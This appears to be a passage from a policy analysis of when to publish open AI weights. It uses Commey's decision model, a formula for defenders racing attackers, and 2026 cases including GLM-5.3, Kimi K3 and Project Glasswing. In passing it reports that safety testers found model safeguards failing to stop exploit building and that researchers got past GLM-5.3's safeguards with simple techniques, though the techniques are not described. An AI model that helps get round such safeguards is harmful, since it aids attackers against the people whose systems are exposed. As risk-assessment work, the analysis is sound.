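The capability lag doesn't supply what is missing from the fourth row. It measures the time between two models' release dates, which, as Commey points out, is different from the time a particular attacker needs to obtain one and from the time before an attack or a patch is in use.

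The Hugging Face intrusion shows how a developer could make progress on the first row. Nobody knows how often hosted models refuse to analyse attack logs, as they did there, or how much difference GLM-5.2 made to the investigation. Commey says finding out would take matched trials. For example, several teams could investigate copies of the same recorded attack, some using a hosted model and others using one on their own machines. A developer could run that trial without publishing anything.

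A developer cannot fully learn how people will use a model's weights until it releases them, and even then it sees little of what private users do. Because it cannot take the weights back, it can apply what it learns only to its next model. It can learn some of this earlier by releasing a smaller version first, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, or by watching what happens after a rival releases a similar model.

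A developer should be able to say what it hopes to learn by waiting. If it wants to know whether a fine-tuned copy can build exploits, it has a good chance of finding out, so p may be well above 5/9. If it is worried about how many amateurs would misuse a free download, it may learn almost nothing from a year of private testing. In the example, waiting would then be worth close to 0, compared with 5 for releasing now. Waiting can still help if defenders use the time to prepare.

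### Commey's four policies

The two-period example treats the public as one group. Commey separates skilled attackers, opportunists and defenders, and compares four policies. Under controlled access, the developer keeps the weights and decides who may use the model. Under a defender-first window, the developer gives selected defenders the model early and publishes the weights on a set date. Under the other two policies, the developer publishes the weights immediately, either with default safeguards or with minimal restrictions. Commey assumes that skilled attackers remove the safeguards but that many opportunists don't.

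Each policy's score is its benefits minus its harms over all future time, minus a one-time irreversible loss. Commey again discounts later years at a rate of 0.35. For open weights, the one-time loss covers the damage that results because nobody can recall the copies. Controlled access can also cause an irreversible loss, for example through a break-in at the provider. The basic version sets the loss for controlled access to zero, but the later tests vary it up to 0.65, the same upper limit as for safeguarded open weights.

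| Policy | Benefit per year | One-time loss | Score in the basic version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | 0.08 | 0 | −1.459 |
| Defender-first window | 0.17, then 0.34 after release | 0.38, postponed until release | −1.067 |
| Safeguarded open weights | 0.34 | 0.38 | −1.112 |
| Minimally restricted open weights | 0.40 | 0.52 | −1.955 |

The window scores best, at a length of 1.72 years. Commey warns against treating that length as a recommendation because it is close to the model's two-year maximum.

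All these inputs are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on them. Safeguarded release brings 0.26 more benefit a year than controlled access. Discounted at 0.35, that adds up to about 0.74, nearly twice the one-time loss of 0.38. Someone who thought the benefits of release were half as large, or the permanent damage twice as large, would start from a position much less favourable to release. The discount rate also makes persistent dangers look small, because at 0.35, harm five years from now counts for only about 17% as much as the same harm today.

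### The speed at which release wins

Commey also derives a threshold, using a simplified version in which harm rises in proportion to attackers' ability. Suppose skilled attackers would do 100 units of discounted harm if they had the model from the first day. If the developer keeps control and attackers find substitutes at a rate λ, they still do a fraction λ ÷ (λ + ρ) of that harm, where ρ is the discount rate. With Commey's illustrative rate of 0.95 a year for attackers, that is 73 units.

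Now suppose that attackers would never find a substitute, and that in this case release would be worse than control by 60 units. This shortfall includes the attackers' 100 units, plus misuse by opportunists and the irreversible loss, minus everything good about the release. As attackers get faster, control prevents less of their harm, and release catches up. It overtakes control when the harm that would happen anyway exceeds 60 units. With θ (theta) for the shortfall as a share of the attackers' harm, here 0.6, the threshold is

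λ* = ρ × θ ÷ (1 − θ)

which gives 0.35 × 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or about 0.53 a year. Release wins if attackers would need less than 1.9 years on average to find a substitute. If θ were 0.8, they would have to be much faster, with an average wait below about 8.6 months.

An irreversible loss from control makes release the better choice sooner. If controlled access caused a one-time loss of 10 units, the shortfall would drop from 60 to 50 and the threshold would be 0.35 a year, which corresponds to an average wait of about 2.9 years. A larger irreversible loss from release has the opposite effect.

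There may be no threshold. If opportunists would do so much damage that the shortfall reaches 100 units or more, control is better however fast skilled attackers are. If release is already better when attackers have no substitute, their speed doesn't matter either. The comparison therefore depends on more than the advantage that withholding can give attackers over defenders.

In Commey's model, however, the developer commits to a policy at the start and can't revise it in light of new information, so it can't cancel a planned release after a bad test result. Controlled access in the model therefore means withholding the weights permanently, whereas the asymmetry claim is an argument for withholding them for now. A developer with a good test and a willingness to publish could follow a fifth policy of withholding the weights until the test shows whether to release them. The scores leave this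 policy out, so they probably understate the case for waiting.

### How to read the 2,048 settings

Nobody knows the true values of the inputs, so Commey varied thirteen of them over chosen ranges and computed the best policy for 2,048 evenly spread combinations. Safeguarded open weights were best in 43.6% of the combinations, the defender-first window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%.

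The 43.6% figure is the share of tested combinations in which safeguarded release is the best choice. Commey says explicitly that these shares are not the probabilities that each choice is right. They depend on which combinations the analyst includes. Suppose control is best whenever misuse exceeds 1 on some scale. Control will then be best for half the values between 0 and 2, but for three-quarters of the values between 0 and 4. An analyst who tests the wider range will therefore get a higher share for control without having learned anything more about how much misuse there is.

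Commey's results depend on the ranges chosen for the thirteen inputs. Narrowing all the ranges lowers control's share from 18.3% to 7.7%. Widening them raises it to 32.3%, almost level with safeguarded open weights at 33.4%. Some combinations are also less plausible than others because they pair values that may never occur together. The analysis keeps some assumptions fixed, including the discount rate and the ranking of the three kinds of release by benefit.

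In 6.9% of the combinations, the best policy beats the next best by less than 0.01. These near ties are most common where the defender-first window is best, because a window of a few days is almost the same policy as immediate safeguarded release.

The shares are more useful for finding out which inputs are worth measuring. The table compares how often control is the better choice when one input is in the lowest quarter of its range and when it is in the highest, while the other twelve vary.

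| Input | Control's share, lowest quarter | Control's share, highest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse by opportunists | 2.5% | 38.2% |
| Extra benefits of release | 31.5% | 6.5% |
| One-time loss from control | 25.8% | 12.7% |
| Speed of skilled attackers relative to defenders | 25.3% | 12.9% |

Public arguments about withholding often focus on whether spies and criminal gangs will get the weights anyway (the last row). In Commey's model, the number of opportunists and the size of the benefits matter more. A developer with good evidence that its model would tempt many opportunists should look at the combinations with high misuse and ignore the overall 18.3%. Unfortunately, hosted testing gives some of its weakest evidence about misuse by opportunists.

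## Choosing between immediate, staged and no release

A developer can publish the weights now, keep them private forever, or widen access in steps, giving up some control at each one. The table lists six options, ordered roughly by how long the public waits for the weights.

| Option | What the developer can still reverse | Main cost | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate release | Only its plans for the next model | Public testing comes too late to stop the release | Outside testers find abilities that the developer missed |
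| Hosted access first | Everything, until it publishes the weights | People who need their own copy have to wait | The release date arrives and nobody has acted on what the service revealed |
| Selected defenders first | The partners' hosted access and the plan to publish | Defenders outside the group wait, and may be exposed | Partners find flaws much faster than users install fixes |
| Release once stronger models exist | Everything, until it publishes the weights | The weights lose value as they age | Comparable weights have been public for months and nobody has proposed a release |
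| Access for vetted researchers | Hosted access, but not copies it has sent out | Vetting, secure machines and staff | A copy leaks, or good applicants wait for months |
| Indefinite withholding | The decision itself, while the files survive | Lost research and independent use | Nobody can say what evidence would change the decision |

### Immediate release

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI published its assessment on 8 July, 22 days later. If the assessment had been alarming, defenders could have used the warning, but Z.ai could no longer have withheld the model.

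This matters less when a model adds little to what people can already download. Developers can also test a model before an immediate release. Commey notes that OpenAI published gpt-oss on the day it announced the model, after testing fine-tuned copies for misuse. A developer can also invite outside testers in private before announcing and publishing a model on the same day.

### Kimi K3, hosted for eleven days

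Moonshot opened hosted access to Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July, the deadline it had set. The British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, used the gap to test the model together and published their results on 23 July, four days before the weights came out. They found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to build exploits or attack networks. They also concluded that it could break into small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone gave it a way in.

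The institutes ran only some of their usual tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and they based their estimate of the model's overall hacking ability on a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

The delay gave the public an independent warning before the release, which GLM-5.2's users never had, but the warning didn't change the release date. A developer that wants a hosted stage to work as a safety measure has to decide in advance which results would postpone publication. It also needs to run the service long enough to learn from it. Eleven days of records would show little about, for example, how often banned users return under new names.

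Some people who wanted to use Kimi K3 on 27 July could not. According to Commey, Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 linked processors, which few hospitals or small companies have. Commey therefore suggests recording four dates for each model: when it was announced, when hosted access began, when the weights were published, and when a particular group could run it.

### Project Glasswing

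Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from commercial release. Instead, it launched Project Glasswing, which gave the model to selected organisations for defensive work (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). The research group Epoch AI describes Glasswing as an initiative of more than $100 million to protect the world's most critical software.

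Anthropic widened access in June, but only on its own servers, offering Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted organisations. Baptista and Chen reported in August that this arrangement was still in place. Anthropic never set a date for publishing weights, so Glasswing gave defenders early access but withheld the weights indefinitely.

Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, say the project gave defenders a head start before malicious actors had similar models, and that such models "have now arrived" with GLM-5.3. The head start lasted 140 days, counted from the announcement of Mythos Preview to the publication of GLM-5.3's weights.

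Partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, which is the best evidence that any of the three delays helped defenders. But a flaw stays dangerous until somebody writes a fix and users install it. In April Chmura expected more attacks on flaws that were already known but unpatched. Judging Glasswing properly requires knowing how many affected systems had working fixes by late August.

Epoch AI reports that sceptics doubt the caution was necessary because, they argue, GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests, yet its launch caused no catastrophe. This is a fair objection to the more dramatic warnings about Mythos, but a weaker argument for publishing weights, because OpenAI kept GPT-5.5 on its own servers, where the company could monitor accounts and block requests.

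### GLM-5.3, held back for about two weeks

On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that the company acknowledged it would lose control over how people used or changed the model once the weights were public.

Z.ai combined two of the options in the table. Customers could use the hosted model immediately, but KrASIA reports that the company limited the most sensitive hacking functions to selected partners and verified users. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers and opened a website listing flaws its models had found. According to Axios, Z.ai counts more than 2,400 flaws, including some in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet.

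The technology company noze dates the publication of the weights to 25 August, three days ahead of schedule, which makes the delay eleven days, the same as for Kimi K3. Z.ai published the full GLM-5.3, with 753 billion weights, and a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, with 321 billion. The figure of about 320 billion sometimes given for GLM-5.3 is for Flash. By 2 September people had downloaded the full model 94,403 times and Flash 441,348 times, and volunteers had made compressed copies.

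The delay seems to have achieved less than Z.ai promised. The model card lists scores for coding and hacking but no results from the safety tests. Anthropic's researchers later got past the model's safeguards with simple techniques in most attempts, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The main outside assessments came too late to affect the release. CAISI published on 17 September, and Pogorelec reported the security company Irregular's results on 30 October.

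The delay did give other people notice. On 17 August OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with such skills would probably speed up attacks considerably, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The selected partners may also have fixed important flaws, but no one can credit the delay for those fixes until Z.ai publishes what they fixed and when.

Z.ai kept one control after releasing the full model. Its licence requires hosting companies with more than $10 billion in yearly revenue to pass a Z.ai security review before they use the model commercially. This covers the largest cloud providers but not smaller hosts or criminals, and it doesn't apply to Flash.

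### The chance that defenders finish first

Commey gives a formula for judging such windows. It is the chance that a selected defender puts working protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public gets the weights:

[μ ÷ (μ + λ)] × [1 − exp(−(μ + λ)τ)]

Here μ is the yearly rate at which defenders turn access into working protection, λ is the yearly rate at which attackers find a substitute, and τ is the window's length in years. Commey's illustrative values are 2.5 for μ and 0.95 for λ, so defenders need 4.8 months on average and attackers about a year.

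The formula describes a race with a deadline. The first factor, μ ÷ (μ + λ), is the chance that defenders would win without a deadline, which is 2.5 ÷ 3.45, or 72%. The second factor is the chance that either side finishes before the deadline, τ. Defenders are still working at time τ with probability exp(−μτ), and attackers are still looking with probability exp(−λτ), so the chance that at least one has finished is 1 − exp(−(μ + λ)τ). In a two-week window, this is only 12%, so defenders win in time with a probability of 0.72 × 0.12, or about 9%. In a five-month window, it is 76%, which gives defenders about a 55% chance.

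The table shows how these results change with other rates. The λ of 2.18 comes from the 5.5-month lag in hacking ability. Commey uses the last pair of rates as a cautionary example.

| Defenders' rate μ | Attackers' rate λ | 2 weeks | 5 months | 1 year | No deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.95 | 9% | 55% | 70% | 72% |
| 2.5 | 2.18 | 9% | 46% | 53% | 53% |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 2% | 16% | 26% | 34% |
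| 0.5 | 4 | 2% | 9% | 11% | 11% |

Over two weeks, the result depends almost entirely on how fast defenders work, because attackers have little time to find anything. Over a year, both rates matter a great deal. With the last pair of rates, extending the window beyond a year gains almost nothing, because attackers will usually have a substitute by then.

The 9% and 55% figures aren't reliable unless μ has been measured. A developer can measure it by recording when each partner received the model, when it had a tested fix, and when most users had installed the fix. The average of these times isn't enough, because this formula also assumes a constant rate. If testing and distributing a fix always takes at least three weeks, the true chance of finishing within a two-week window is zero.

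Measuring λ is harder, and the lag between published models is only a rough guide to it.

The developer also needs to know what share of the world's vulnerable systems its partners protect. The formula describes one typical deployment, so 55% doesn't mean that 55% of vulnerable systems become safe. In a wider model, Commey assumes that selected defenders have about half the reach of everyone who could help after a release. The formula also leaves out the possibility that fixes fail or that partners leak the AI model.

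Glasswing shows that the deadline can also be difficult to choose. Anthropic had set none, so with Commey's rates, the estimate in April should have been the 72% chance of success for a window with no deadline. Entering Glasswing's actual length, nearly five months, gives about 55%, but this counts the release of GLM-5.3 twice. That rival's release ended the head start, and Commey's λ already includes rivals' releases.

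Commey recommends ending a window when defenders reach agreed milestones, such as tested patches, coverage of widely used open-source components, and help for organisations that can't install fixes alone. This is better than picking a number of weeks, but milestones can slip for years, so the developer should also set a date for deciding what to do if they haven't been met.

### Later release, vetted researchers and indefinite withholding

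A developer that plans to release its weights once stronger models exist has to specify whether those models must be downloadable or can be hosted. For attackers who want to work unobserved, a stronger hosted model is a poor substitute for weights they can download, so releasing the old weights could still add risk. If the developer waits for stronger downloadable models, the release should add little risk for most uses, but it will also bring smaller benefits.

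Vetted access suits a model that is too dangerous to publish but useful to science. Özcan and colleagues suggest letting credentialed researchers download such models under rules like those of dbGaP and the UK Biobank, two repositories that share sensitive medical data with approved scientists. For others they suggest sandboxes, in which people experiment on controlled machines without receiving the weights. A developer can close a sandbox the same day if something goes wrong, but it can't take back a downloaded copy from a researcher who keeps it. Meta's LLaMA leaked a week after Meta began sharing it with approved researchers. Özcan and colleagues warn that these arrangements need continuing funding, monitoring and staff. Without them, a vetting programme can exist but admit hardly anybody.

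Özcan and colleagues also accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without access to them. This is the strongest argument for indefinite withholding. The clearest example is a model that could help amateurs start a pandemic while DNA screening and other defences are weak. Because those defences can change, someone still has to check periodically whether withholding is justified. Without such checks, a model can stay withheld by default, as OpenAI's silence about GPT-3's weights shows.

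### Four rules for deciding

GLM-5.3 is a useful test of the rules that people have proposed, because they lead to different answers about it.

*Beyond the Binary*, by Özcan and colleagues, proposes widening access in proportion to demonstrated safety. Public institutes would set the thresholds, and a developer would have to make a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its model meets them. GLM-5.3 could build exploits nearly as well as Mythos Preview and had weak safeguards, so under this proposal it would probably have gone only to vetted users. Demonstrating safety is difficult, however. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". That same month, Anthropic wrote about Claude Opus 4.6 that it may soon be difficult or impossible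 to rule out the next level of danger. A restriction meant to be temporary would become permanent if lifting it required proof that nobody could supply.

Buytaert puts the burden of proof on a government that wants to block a release. The government must show, with clear evidence, that publication would make catastrophic harm much easier and that a block would meaningfully reduce the danger. Catastrophic here means mass deaths or comparable damage to society, so ordinary fraud doesn't count. This test would probably have allowed the release of GLM-5.3, since nobody had clear evidence of harm on that scale. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), from Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, gives a reason to doubt that a block would reduce the danger. It argues that bans near the frontier can't work because training a strong model is cheap compared with running it for millions of users,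 so another country will train one and publish it.

A government should need strong reasons to overrule a developer, but a developer can reasonably withhold its own model on weaker evidence. Buytaert's second question still matters, because a company gains little by delaying public access for only a few weeks unless defenders can use that time.

A government also needs the legal power to block a release. The licensing bills in Congress that Ben Brooks described in 2025 would have given the US government that power by letting it refuse a licence. In July 2026 the White House floated different measures, including sanctions and a ban on American companies using Chinese models (RedMonk, 2026). A ban on use would not stop Moonshot and Z.ai from publishing weights. At each review, an American developer should check whether Congress is considering or has passed a requirement for approval before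 release.

Developers often don't say which attackers they are worried about, so their test results are hard to interpret. Zhang asks them to describe each kind of attacker before testing, using six attributes: technical skill with AI, knowledge of the field, organisation, equipment, money and time. One of Zhang's examples is a radicalised microbiology graduate student who works alone in a university laboratory with under $1,000. The student already knows the science, so the tests should measure whether the model helps with planning, and the participants should have similar training. Another example is a criminal gang of five with rented servers and more money but little knowledge of its targets. For the gang, the tests should measure whether the model speeds up research on a target over several sessions.

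Writing the attacker profile before testing stops a developer from choosing a weak hypothetical attacker once the results are in. Medical researchers register their analysis plans before a trial for a similar reason, and Zhang suggests a public registry of profiles. Under this method, Z.ai would have had to state which attackers its safety tests for GLM-5.3 covered, but the method wouldn't have settled whether to publish the model, because Zhang leaves staged release and acceptable risk to later work.

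The last rule is to release only models that are behind the frontier. OpenAI relied on a version of it for gpt-oss. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan and colleagues object that this is "a moving target" that the company judges by its own standards, without outside oversight. They add that DeepSeek and Alibaba released similar models within weeks and presented no comparable tests. The rule can also miss a model like GLM-5.3, which trailed the best American models but was the best at hacking among models that anyone can run privately. A developer that uses this rule should therefore compare its model with other downloadable weights, at least for uses where monitoring matters.

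I would not pick a single winner.

The rules apply to different decisions, so a developer can combine them. It can use Zhang's profiles to design the tests, Özcan and colleagues' tiers to choose who gets access, and Buytaert's second question to check whether waiting would achieve anything.

### A written decision with a review date

The procedure below is short enough for a small company. It draws on the release memorandum that Commey recommends, with a review date added.

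1. Name the abilities that cause concern and describe the likely attackers, before testing begins.
2. Test a copy that skilled people have fine-tuned for misuse, and have outsiders check the result.
3. For each group, estimate its chance of having a comparable model by a stated date, with and without the release. With Commey's illustrative rates, skilled attackers would have one within a year in 61% of cases without the release and ordinary defenders in 50%. An immediate release raises both figures to 100%.
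4. List the losses that a later release wouldn't repair, and the chance of a leak.
5. Choose one of the six options, and write down the sign that would show it is failing.
6. If the weights stay private, name the person responsible, the review date and the conditions for release.

The record should separate commercial reasons from safety reasons, because commercial motives, though legitimate in business, are not evidence about risk. Commey points out that closed access protects a company's subscription income whether or not it makes anyone safer, and that a company may publish weights to undercut a competitor while other people are harmed by misuse.

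For hacking, a review every three months seems about right, since AISI puts open-weight models only four to seven months behind closed ones and a year-old comparison would be out of date. For biological risks, where defences change more slowly, a yearly review may be enough if the developer also watches for sudden changes. Commey lists four events that should reopen any decision early: new weights from abroad, a large fall in the cost of running models, evidence that users are removing safeguards, and a failure to deliver promised protections.

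The conditions for release should be specific enough for an outsider to check, which rules out "when it is safe" because nobody could show that it had been met. A developer worried about exploits might agree to publish the weights when a comparable open-weight model has been available for three months, or when its partners have fixed the serious flaws that the model found and most users have installed the fixes. In either case, a fine-tuned copy should also show no new dangerous ability in a fresh test.

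If a review is missed, the decision should go to the company's board, which would then have to publish its reasons for continuing to withhold the weights or set a date for release. The weights should not be published automatically, since an oversight would then lead to a permanent release.
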